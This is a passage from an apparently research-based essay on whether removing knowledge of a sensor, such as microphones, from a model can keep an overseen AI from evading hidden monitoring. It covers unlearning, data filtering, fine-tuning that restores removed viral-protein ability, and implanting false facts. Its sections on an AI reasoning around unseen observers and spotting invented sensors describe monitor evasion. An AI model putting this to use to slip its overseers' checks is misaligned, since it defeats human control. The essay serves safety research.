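|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest route through a network | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| KMP | Searches for a word in a text | 0% | 3% | 86% |
| Strassen | Multiplies grids of numbers quickly | 0% | 0% | 88% |
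| Hierholzer | Finds a route that uses every link once | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Average of all 20 | | 35% | 41% | 73% |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never reinvented by any of the three models without hints. The ones they reinvented were mostly simple. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as easier, but none of the six hardest. Feedback kept the models trying for longer but didn't help them reinvent any more algorithms. Zhao and colleagues treat these figures as a rough upper limit on what the models could reinvent, because some of the knowledge may have survived unlearning.

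Success also fell by between 19% and 39% when the researchers left a model's weights alone and only stopped it from writing an algorithm's name. So a model may rely on a word to reach other things it knows, and deleting the word "microphone" might disrupt its thinking about microphones more than we would expect from the physics alone. But it wouldn't stop a model that reached the same idea another way.

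These models are small, and stronger ones have taken harder tests. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one, force equals mass times velocity rather than mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and a third, called Decay World, has invented laws in four areas. The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to infer the rules, write them in a usable form and make numerical predictions about new cases. They passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and in none of the 15 in Decay World. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reported none when it reviewed its own work.

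How the models failed is more relevant to microphones than their pass rate. In Decay World, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong because they reverted to real physics. A model that has lost only its knowledge of microphones can use real physics, so reverting to it would help. To suspect that microphones are possible, the model would also only need to know that louder sounds move a membrane further, not how much further.

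Some people doubt that language models can make the largest scientific leaps. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) questions whether generalising from data and deducing consequences could together produce an idea like Max Planck's. He explained the light from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, which had no place in the physics of the day. Even if this doubt is justified, a model might still work out how to make a microphone, which needed no new physics.

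Frontier models have already found new results within existing frameworks. Zhang notes that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and nine outside mathematicians helped verify the result. That model was given a precisely stated problem, whereas nobody would ask an excised model whether sound could become a signal. But the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those that failed to reinvent KMP, and larger filtered models retain more ability on removed subjects. A developer should expect a leading model to be able to derive the microphone if it has a reason to look for one.

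Inventiveness can also produce false ideas. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tested models on materials science and genomics results that postdate their training data. It argues that models trade more made-up answers for more discoveries, at a rate that depends on how ambiguous the field's unexplored possibilities are. A model without knowledge of microphones might imagine several listening devices, some of which couldn't work. These mistakes give the vault's owner little protection, since an AI that prepares for an impossible listening device will often defeat a real one too.

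### From a vibrating membrane to a recorder

To see what a model would need to derive a microphone, suppose its training covered school physics but not sound recording. That training would include the facts that sound is a pattern of changing air pressure and that changing pressure pushes on whatever it reaches. A thin, light membrane will therefore move back and forth in time with the sound.

It also knows that moving a wire through a magnetic field produces a voltage. If the wire has length *ℓ* and moves at speed *v* at right angles to a field of strength *B*, the voltage is

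*ε* = *Bℓv*

Suppose somebody glues a coil of wire to the membrane and places it in the field of a magnet. Ordinary speech a metre away moves the air at up to about 0.05 millimetres per second. If the membrane moves as fast as the air, and the coil has 5 metres of wire in a field of 0.5 tesla, the coil produces 0.5 × 5 × 0.00005 volts, or about an eighth of a millivolt, which is small but measurable. The voltage rises and falls with the speech, so a device that records the voltage also records the speech.

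A model that can reason this far has designed a dynamic microphone. It needed to know how sound behaves, how motion can produce a voltage, and that a varying voltage can carry a message. A developer could try to prevent this by removing one of these, but other knowledge depends on each of them, and other microphone designs don't need some of them.

| Knowledge to remove | What else depends on it | Ways left to record sound |
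|---|---|---|
| Sound is vibration that can move a surface | Hearing, speech, musical instruments, ultrasound scans | Almost none, as nearly every design begins here |
| A wire moving in a magnetic field produces a voltage | Power stations, transformers, bicycle dynamos | Crystals that produce a voltage when squeezed, or carbon grains that conduct better under pressure |
| A varying voltage can carry a message | Telegraphs, computer networks, much of neuroscience | A needle that scratches the vibrations into wax |

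Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the Weasleys, but here the supporting facts are laws of nature. A model without the link between motion and voltage would not know how power stations work, but it could still think of a crystal microphone. Removing the physics of sound is the only single cut that would block nearly every microphone design. Even then, the model would know that people and dogs can hear, which proves that something can turn sound into information.

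Knowing the facts behind an invention doesn't guarantee that someone will invent it. Michael Faraday discovered the link between motion and voltage in 1831, and Bell patented the telephone 45 years later. The delay may mean that the step was harder than it looks in hindsight, or that few people were looking for it. A model that plans burglaries past a hidden observer has a much better reason to look than people did then.

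It also doesn't need to complete the design. Suppose a thief's soft shoes cost the AI's plan *c*, and being overheard would cost it *L*. The AI should include the shoes if the probability *p* that somebody can hear the thief satisfies

*p* > *c* / *L*

If being overheard is a thousand times worse than the trouble of finding the shoes, a chance of being overheard above 0.1% is enough to make finding them worthwhile. The AI can reach that estimate just by knowing that people have ears and that someone might be standing outside the door. The removal would have to make the AI nearly certain that nobody could hear, and not knowing about microphones would not by itself make it that certain.

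Excision still has some effect. An AI that has read spy novels will think of hidden microphones at once, while one that was never taught about microphones might not consider them at all. Ignorance also makes some mistakes more likely. For example, an AI that knows only about ears might silence footsteps and ignore a faint high-pitched hum that a microphone could pick up but a person couldn't hear.

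### Telling a model about tigers

Someone can simply tell a model what it was never taught. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes unlearning insufficient to stop a model from doing forbidden things, even if the removal is perfect. In their example, a model knows six basic features that can be used to define animals: anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

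If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model keeps the features, since it needs them to reason about zebras. A user can then write in the prompt that a certain word means a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues write the result as

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

where *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning and *X̂* is the forbidden material. In words, the treated model with the right prompt behaves like the untreated one. They make the same point about bombs. A model trained without the word could still derive a recipe if a user described a substance with the right properties and the model knew enough chemistry. No removal method can do better than never having trained on the material, and even that fails here.

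They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to be imperfect because the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on its context. They also consider teaching the model which knowledge is off limits, but then a person who is refused help making a particular chemical can learn from the refusal that the recipe is worth pursuing.

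Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recombine harmless facts into something dangerous, but argue that removal is still worthwhile. Most attackers have limited resources, so they see making this harder as a useful goal in itself. They would pair removal with filters on prompts and answers, which they think are better suited to catching what a model works out for itself.

A removed ability may also take more than information to restore. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't do every task perfectly from a description alone, and the algorithm experiment supports this to some extent. With a full explanation of Hierholzer's algorithm in the prompt, the three models succeeded in only 5%, 19% and 13% of attempts. Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length had solved nearly all the problems. On average, though, an explanation restored most of the missing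 ability, and one of the models did better with it than its original version had. The failures may also reflect reluctance or confusion caused by unlearning, rather than lost skill, although the researchers had kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to avoid this.

Whether practice matters depends on what the removal is meant to prevent. Making a pathogen takes practical skill at many difficult steps, but a thief avoiding microphones only needs to be quiet. One sentence in a prompt can tell the AI this, and practice would not improve that advice much.

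In the vault scheme, the owner supplies that sentence by describing the disc on the wall, which is a step-by-step hint for a microphone. The AI then also gets practice from the recordings. The scheme's supporters might reply that it needs the AI to be ignorant only until training starts, when the AI meets the microphone as something hypothetical. But a developer who wants to prevent misuse would need the ignorance to last much longer.

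An AI could learn about a missing sensor even sooner from other sources. If it can search the web, it can find out about microphones without knowing the word, by asking how somebody outside a closed room might learn what people said inside. The owner could filter the search results, but would have to catch the same passing mentions that make training text hard to filter, and do it for every search. An AI with other instruments could find out by experiment. For example, a sensitive enough vibration sensor on the vault door will pick up the speech of somebody beside it, so it already works as a poor microphone.

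A developer could clear what the AI has read in a prompt by starting a new conversation. That stops working if the AI keeps notes between tasks, or if the developer keeps training it on its own experience, because what it learned from a single useful search about eavesdropping could end up in the weights. The developer would then have to filter each new batch of experience as carefully as the original training text, for as long as the AI was in use.

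## What does removing a category cost in general performance?

Christiano objected to hiding a type of sensor partly because it would probably make the AI worse at other things. He asked how a model could know a lot about human civilisation without knowing that people can build a microphone. If the developer removes only knowledge of the device, the model could still infer it from its other knowledge. Removing that other knowledge too would make the model much less useful.

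Millidge was more optimistic about removing knowledge of alignment research. He accepted that an AI that knows nothing is both very safe and useless. But he thought developers were at a point where models could become much safer with very little loss of ability, so hiding alignment research from a model might greatly improve safety while barely reducing general ability.

Both could be right, though neither measured the trade-off between removal and general performance. Alignment research is a small subject found mostly on a few websites, whereas most writing about modern life contains traces of microphones. Removing knowledge of alignment research could therefore reduce general performance much less than removing knowledge of microphones.

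An AI's performance depends on what it knows as well as how well it reasons. An online argument about a more extreme proposal illustrates this. The proposal was to train an AI only on data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like beings had built it and atoms obeyed different laws. One participant hoped this wouldn't reduce performance. A critic asked them to imagine two teams. Team A's AI understands people and their technology, economy and language, while Team B's AI knows nothing about any of these. Even if Team B's AI reasons just as well, Team A's AI can do many jobs that Team B's can't.

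The critic's example was designing a faster computer chip. The AI would have to know in detail how existing chip factories work and which tools are available, and it would need an English description of what counts as a working chip. A general AI should also be able to buy land for a new factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Hardly any of this would be the same in the octopuses' universe. The critic thought such an ignorant AI might help a little with testing alignment ideas safely, but doubted that it could do anything important in the world. The other participant conceded that this might be a big problem, but still wanted experiments to find out how ignorant an AI could be and still be useful.

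### Four kinds of cost

Removing a category of knowledge makes a model worse at tasks that need it. A model without knowledge of microphones can't tell a user why nobody can hear them on a video call. Better removal methods can't reduce this loss, because the developer meant to remove that ability. The developer can only remove less, or give the task to another model.

A loss of general skill would be more serious, because a model uses reading, reasoning and arithmetic in every task. The loss could come from training on less text, or from a removal method that damages the network. Most experiments measure this loss, and it is usually small. Filtering and GRAM, for example, left general ability almost unchanged.

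Removing a category can weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects even when its general skill is unaffected. For example, removing knowledge of microphones could unintentionally damage knowledge of telephones, loudspeakers, hearing aids and acoustics, because these subjects share words, physics and history with microphones.

Removing a category may also make the model worse at recognising danger. If a thief hides a microphone in the guards' office to learn the code to the vault, an AI guard that knows nothing about microphones may see the device on camera and not report it.

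### Why a microphone costs more than a virus

How much general performance a model loses depends partly on how much of the training data the subject takes up, how many other subjects use it, and how much everyday writing takes it for granted. Virology is most closely linked to other parts of biology, whereas music, journalism, politics, film, policing and medicine all rely on microphones.

The effect on general performance also depends on how basic the removed knowledge is. A developer who wants to prevent bioterrorism can remove only specialist knowledge and let the model know that viruses exist, that they make people ill and that vaccines help. The vault scheme requires the AI not to know that microphones exist at all, which is the most widely known fact about them.

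The count below is an illustration, and all the numbers are guesses. In it, a hypothetical developer sorts 100,000 ordinary web pages by how they involve each subject, counting each page once.

| Kind of page | Virology | Microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the subject | 400 | 30 |
| Names it in passing | 3,000 | 500 |
| Never names it, but makes sense only if it exists | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Pages to delete | 400 | 12,530 |

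Pages in the third row might mention a phone call, a podcast, a hit song or a film with dialogue. By these guesses, the developer would delete 0.4% of the pages to remove specialist virology and about 12.5% to remove microphones, roughly thirty times as many. Even if the microphone figure is three times too high, removing microphones would still delete about ten times as many pages.

The deleted pages would also be a biased sample. They would include most accounts of twentieth-century politics and entertainment, and similar text couldn't replace them because it would have to be deleted for the same reason. Losing 12.5% of all text at random would probably do little harm, since a developer could replace it with similar text.

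A developer could instead have another model rewrite the pages, changing "she phoned" to "she wrote". Language models could do this for single sentences, but the rewritten texts would also have to be consistent with each other. For example, they would need to explain how Franklin D. Roosevelt spoke to millions of Americans in their homes during the Depression. If they gave a false explanation, the model trained on them would learn false history, and if they gave none, it might notice the gap.

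### Image generators that had seen too few people

A filter can remove more than its target, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022. The company had used an automatic classifier to filter adult content out of the training images. It explained in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had also "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The new model was better at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

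The filter's threshold explains how this could happen. According to the model card *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, the developers set it at 0.1 for version 2.0, so the filter excluded any image it rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe. That presumably removed many harmless pictures of people on beaches or in sports kit. For version 2.1, released a few weeks later, the developers raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the existing model further, with 220,000 extra steps for the smaller version.

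Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1 but gave no measurements. It also said it had used more data and more training, so the change to the filter may not explain all of the improvement. The evidence is weaker still for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in 2024, which produced badly distorted bodies. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) describes users who suspected that the company's censorship was to blame. The Decoder reported that the company admitted the release had fallen short, and that users had found problems with poses that were rare in the training data.

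In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on about 8 million pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones. A classifier had flagged 96,000 of the original images, or 1.2%, for nudity, violence, weapons or other unsafe content. Removing all of them made no measurable difference to three standard scores for image quality and for how well pictures matched their descriptions.

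The two cases differ mainly in how many harmless images the filter removed along with the unsafe ones. Removing 1.2% of a dataset leaves plenty of images of people, but the Stable Diffusion 2.0 filter evidently left too few. However, Friedrich and colleagues used scores that are averaged over a wide range of everyday scenes, so they might not reveal a modest loss in one area, such as drawing hands.

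Removing the unsafe images also only partly removed the model's ability to produce them. The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images. The model trained on the original data produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the model trained without any flagged images. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers, 14.7% of the pool, lowered the rate to 13.6%. The researchers think the model can combine harmless things it has learned into something unsafe. The small loss in general performance and the limited effect on unsafe output probably have the same cause, since the rest of the data supplies much of what the filter removed.

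### Proteins and genomes without viruses

Biology has produced some of the cleanest measurements, because researchers can sort genetic sequences by the organism they come from. Protein language models process the amino acids in a protein much as text models process words, and genome models do the same with DNA. Both can help with research into medicines, and potentially with the design of dangerous viruses. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 therefore excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. In its developers' tests, the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

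Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran the comparison at five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries in the database. In the model with 650 million parameters, the filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. At every size, the loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.006.

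Removing viral proteins from the training data also reduced how much the models improved on those proteins with size. The researchers used each model to rank mutations by their effects and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect. From the smallest to the largest size, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, both rose by about 0.23. The two largest filtered models even became slightly better at predicting which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch each other.

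This experiment came about as close as any has to removing a category without hurting general performance, seemingly because the category is easy to separate. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model lost ability mostly on those families and kept it on the rest. The model evidently learned little from viral proteins that it needed elsewhere. Knowledge of microphones would be much harder to separate from knowledge of twentieth-century history.

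Related material can still teach a model about an excluded category. *ViroBench* (2026) tested genome models on classifying viruses. Models trained on a wide range of viruses usually beat much larger ones that weren't, but the largest version of Evo 2 rivalled models specialised for viruses. AIDO.DNA-7B was also highly competitive, although its training data contained no viral sequences. *ViroBench* suggests that it learned from remnants of ancient viruses embedded in the genomes of their hosts. Similarly, passing mentions of microphones would remain in a text dataset after a developer deleted every page about them.

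Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing ability by fine-tuning their filtered models on the viral proteins they had held back. Even the largest matched the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences after $47 to $79 worth of chip time. The fine-tuning made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, and this loss was larger than the one from filtering.

Restoring a genome model took even less. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one on a group of related viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took under an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back species as well as it predicted a reference set of other DNA. They got this result for two groups, one that includes the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer and another that causes skin blisters.

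If the missing ability is easy to restore, removing it is less of an obstacle for an ordinary laboratory that needs it, but also for someone planning an attack. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the viral data. They trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2 models, and expect that longer training would have increased the effect of filtering.

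### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Unlearning can badly damage a model's knowledge of subjects close to the target while barely changing its scores on standard tests. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, examined a model that other researchers had treated with RMU to remove hazardous biology, which had lowered its score on a standard test of general knowledge only from 58.5% to 57.4%. They then wrote harmless questions around keywords from the removed material and kept 105 that the removed texts didn't answer. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards, when 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade, which usually meant they were incomplete or gibberish. For example, the treated model couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to medicine and other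 sciences.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. Of the 75 questions they kept from this search, 98.7% got the lowest grade. Because the search looked for failures on purpose, this result shows that many exist but not how often a normal user would meet one. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar gaps in a model that handles images and text, again with only a modest drop in the standard scores.

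Retraining a model on the harmless answers it lost can also bring back the harmful ones. Ko and colleagues tried this on a model that had unlearned harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. After one method of retraining, the model again gave harmful responses to 90% of the test prompts. After another, it did so for only 10%, but a new search found many more harmless questions that it answered badly. Adding the known failures to the retain set and unlearning again fixed some failures and caused others.

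Unlearning usually damages other knowledge less the further that knowledge is from the target. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 small forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and unlearned each one separately. They also wrote multiple-choice questions for one model treated with reversed loss.

| Questions about | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The passages to forget | 61.4% | 52.1% |
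| Other passages on the same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The model lost about three points on unrelated topics for every nine on the target, which is a poor tradeoff. Reversed loss is a crude method, though, and here it had no retain set to limit the damage. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to at least five times its original level on the forgotten passages. Two gentler methods raised perplexity on those passages by only 5% to 65%, so they did less damage but also removed less. The order in the table was the same for all three methods and both models tested.

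Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning anything, using simple statistical models trained on measures such as how similar two sets of texts were in meaning, vocabulary and length. For one topic left out of training, the predictions explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in how far damage spread with reversed loss. A developer could use this method to check which subjects are most at risk from removing knowledge of microphones, although the experiments covered only sets of 50 short passages.

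*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that performance fell most on the retained texts closest to the forget set, and proposes training on those texts more often to prevent this. But training on nearby subjects can bring back the removed knowledge, as RMU's developers found with biology papers.

Some of this harm comes from the removal method rather than the missing knowledge. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. Unlearning harmed performance on some images close to the forgotten ones, where retraining would have preserved it. Leaving a subject out of training should therefore do less harm to related knowledge than removing the subject later.

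Removing a category during pretraining can still damage other knowledge if the method trains the model strongly against that category. *DETER* (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters to become actively bad at predicting medical text while they learned everything else. This made medical knowledge harder to restore, but it also damaged the models' knowledge of biology. Applying the method only to medical words reduced the damage to biology but made medical knowledge easier to restore.

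### Erasing cats and harming tigers

Damage to related concepts is easy to see in image generators. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, used five methods to erase single concepts, such as "cat", from Stable Diffusion. They then asked for pictures of similar things, such as tigers, and used another model to check whether the pictures matched the requests. The table gives average results for ten erased objects.

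| Method | Pictures of the erased concept recognised | Pictures of similar concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% |

UCE hardly harmed similar concepts, but it often failed to remove the target. The other four methods removed much more of the target but lowered recognition of similar concepts by around 20 percentage points. The worst result came from erasing one member of a family, such as goldfish, and then asking for others, such as koi. With Receler, recognition of the other members fell from 92.1% to 36.7%.

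*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept mainly affected others related to it in meaning. Concepts the model had never drawn well, such as the oboe, were exceptions and got worse whatever the researchers erased. If language models behave the same way, removing their knowledge of microphones could also damage obscure knowledge unrelated to sound, which most tests would be unlikely to cover.

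Erasing a whole category at once can also fail. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested erasing "couch" and "teddy bear", each together with a set of related concepts. When all the concepts in a set were erased at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the concepts one after another worked better. None of the models then drew a teddy bear, though two still produced something like a couch.

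### Recognising danger without knowing what it is

Filtered models can still learn to be careful about a subject they don't understand. Rathi and Radford trained a model without medical words, then taught it to refuse medical questions. When they instead deleted whole documents, the model learned this less well and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Even the successful models could detect only that a text was unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models' internal activity could be used to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers, and it worked poorly compared with an ordinary model's. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only some kinds.

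Earlier research on toxic language found that models trained on less of it became worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford argue that the results differ because toxic sentences mostly use words the model knows from harmless ones, so they don't look unfamiliar.

Eavesdropping looks more like the toxic case. A user could ask for help hiding a small device under a colleague's desk and listening from the car park. An AI ignorant of microphones would find no unfamiliar words in the request to alert it, and might treat it as a puzzle or a game. The developer could add a separate monitor that knows about microphones, but would then have to keep the AI from learning about them through the monitor's warnings.

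### The missing measurement

These experiments removed medicine, viruses, weapons, adult images, short Wikipedia passages, or single objects from an image generator. None removed an everyday technology from a strong general model. The closest comparison, between talkie and its modern twin, removes a whole century, and bad scans make the result harder to interpret. The filtered language models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, too few for the long and varied work people now give leading models.

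The results so far support Millidge for subjects that a developer can separate cleanly from the rest. They don't settle Christiano's question, because an experiment that removes 1% or 5% of a dataset is weak evidence about a removal that might need to affect one page in ten. The tests also consisted mostly of short questions, single pictures or predictions of the next piece of a sequence, so they couldn't show whether a model without knowledge of microphones would fail at a longer job with no obvious connection to sound, such as summarising a fraud trial in which the main evidence is a recorded phone call.

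## Can hypothetical questions reveal what was removed?

Even if a developer removes a model's knowledge of microphones, the model or an outsider could still notice signs of the removal. The model might treat a described microphone differently from a device that nobody could build. Practice with microphones then wouldn't teach it how to handle imaginary sensors, which would defeat the vault scheme. Somebody who questions or examines the model might also discover that some of its knowledge is missing, and what that knowledge was. This matters to anyone checking a developer's claim that a model is ignorant, and to attackers deciding which models are worth retraining.

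### Possible devices and impossible ones

Christiano objects that a model could distinguish a removed sensor from an invented one using the knowledge it still has. The model still knows that sound moves things, that people build instruments and that they like to overhear each other, all of which is consistent with microphones existing. An invisible, untouchable camera conflicts with what it knows, because a camera has to absorb light to form a picture, and anything that absorbs light casts a shadow. A model that cautiously assumed people could detect anything physically detectable would make the same distinction.

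In a toy example with invented numbers, a model gives every described device a plausibility between 0 and 1 and treats anything above 0.01 as possible. If a device is possible, the model predicts what it would record. If not, the model treats the data as made up and predicts what a person would make up, which is usually a reassuring picture. The upside-down camera in the table comes from Maxwell, who suggested it alongside excision as a strange device that the owner could still build.

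| Described device | Plausibility | What the model predicts | Can the owner check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that gives upside-down pictures | 0.6 | The real reading | Yes, by building one |
| Microphone, removed from the model's knowledge | 0.4 | The real reading | Yes, by mounting one |
| Invisible, untouchable camera | 0.0001 | What a person would make up | No |

The model passes every test that the owner can run, and fails on the one device for which nobody has a correct reading.

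The owner learns from these tests that the model's cut-off is below 0.4, but the model handles the invisible camera properly only if its cut-off is below 0.0001. Suppose the owner knew at first only that the cut-off was between one in a million and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. Two of the six factors of ten lie below 0.0001, so the chance that the model handles the invisible camera properly is 2/6, or 33.3%. The upside-down camera test rules out cut-offs above 0.6, which raises the chance to 34.6%. The microphone test, which required removing all knowledge of microphones, rules out cut-offs above 0.4 and raises the chance by about one more percentage point, to 35.7%.

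The test would be stronger evidence if the model found the removed device far less plausible. Success with a device it gave a plausibility of 0.001 would raise the chance to 67%. But a real device seems that implausible only to a model with the wrong physics. For example, a model that knew only the science of 1890 might think it impossible to photograph the bones in a living hand, and the owner could then train it on real X-ray pictures. Hiding that much physics would have much greater drawbacks than hiding microphones.

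### How models sort real things from invented ones

Real models need not have a sharp cut-off, but they do seem to sort events by whether they could happen. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people can tell improbable events from impossible ones, and impossible events from inconceivable ones, which make no sense at all, even though they rate the last two as equally unlikely. According to *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), language models' internal representations separate such categories better than their output probabilities do. So a model could put the microphone and the invisible camera in different classes even if it gave both a low probability.

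A simpler test is to ask a model whether something exists. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) had models complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They tested real things such as penicillin, famous fictions such as the Millennium Falcon, and invented names such as tavoxidine. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the real things 87 percentage points more likely to be real than the invented ones, and 85 points more likely than the famous fictions.

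If a model has never read the word "microphone" and is given only the names, it has no more reason to believe in microphones than in something invented, like tavoxidine. The vault scheme needs removed and invented things to look alike in this way. But the owner has to describe how a device works, and the model can use that description to judge whether the device is possible.

The invisible camera may also be more familiar to a model than the microphone. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates claims about things models have never encountered from claims about known fictions, such as words in the invented language Dothraki, because models have probably read about the fictions. An excised microphone is something the model has never encountered, while an invisible camera is closer to a known fiction, since any model that has read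 fairy tales knows about crystal balls, which are similar.

Training can make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, an effect Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. They studied synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on invented documents that portray some claim as true. When they used it on the finished Qwen model, the gap between its scores for real and made-up things shrank from 87 points to 31. The model's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%.

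A vault owner might welcome some drift, because a model that believes in invented companies might also believe in invented cameras. But the training also made the model's preferences less decisive, lowering its score on that measure from 65 to 33. And a model can accept that a camera exists without getting better at working out what it would show. Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift by training the pretrained version of the model on the documents and then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished version, which kept the gap at 70 points.

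### Implanting facts that aren't true

The experiment closest to the microphone question adds false facts to a model instead of removing true ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the fact in the prompt and with editing the weights directly.

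They then pressured the model to give up the fact. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, had a second model argue against it for four turns, and asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for the most absurd facts. Longer reasoning hardly changed this, and models switched positions partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time.

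The researchers also looked inside a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model in which they had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish false statements from true ones, and always tested it on a subject it hadn't trained on.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Could the probe spot it? |
|---|---|---|---|
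| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

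A described microphone resembles the events in the top row. It contradicts nothing an excised model has read, so after some training on real recordings it would probably become ordinary knowledge. The invisible camera resembles the inverse cube law. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If sensors behave like these facts, the model will represent the removed device and the invented one differently, which would support Christiano.

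The effect of plausibility was gradual, unlike the cut-off in the toy example. The more probability the original model assigned to a false fact, the more thoroughly training implanted it. On most of the tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts when it was measured from the model's choices between a true and a false answer. The model's ratings of a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less. A developer could use the model's choices to check how strange a removed sensor still seems to an excised model.

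The probe results need careful interpretation because a probe can pick up on differences that have nothing to do with belief. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the false ones, probably by recognising traces of synthetic text. They also found that the probe relied partly on activity the model normally shows for false claims, and partly on activity for hypothetical scenarios, such as "what if" stories that defy physics. The model may therefore represent some of what it has been taught in much the same way as it represents imaginary things. The probe also relied on activity related to what is normal, probably because the documents often called the implanted facts surprising.

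### Asking for a thought experiment

Maxwell doubted that the AI had to believe in an impossible sensor. The owner could ask about the light instead of asking what a camera in the corner would see. If the light passing through a pinhole at certain coordinates fell on a plane behind it, and a program saved the pattern in a particular camera brand's format, what would the file contain? People do thought experiments like this without much trouble. Maxwell hoped a model would draw on the human concepts it picked up in pretraining, though it might then also copy human mistakes.

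In the toy example, this gets around the cut-off because the question mentions no unlikely device for the plausibility rule to reject. But the owner can still check answers only where there is a real camera, so a model that has merely learned to predict the dataset will still pass.

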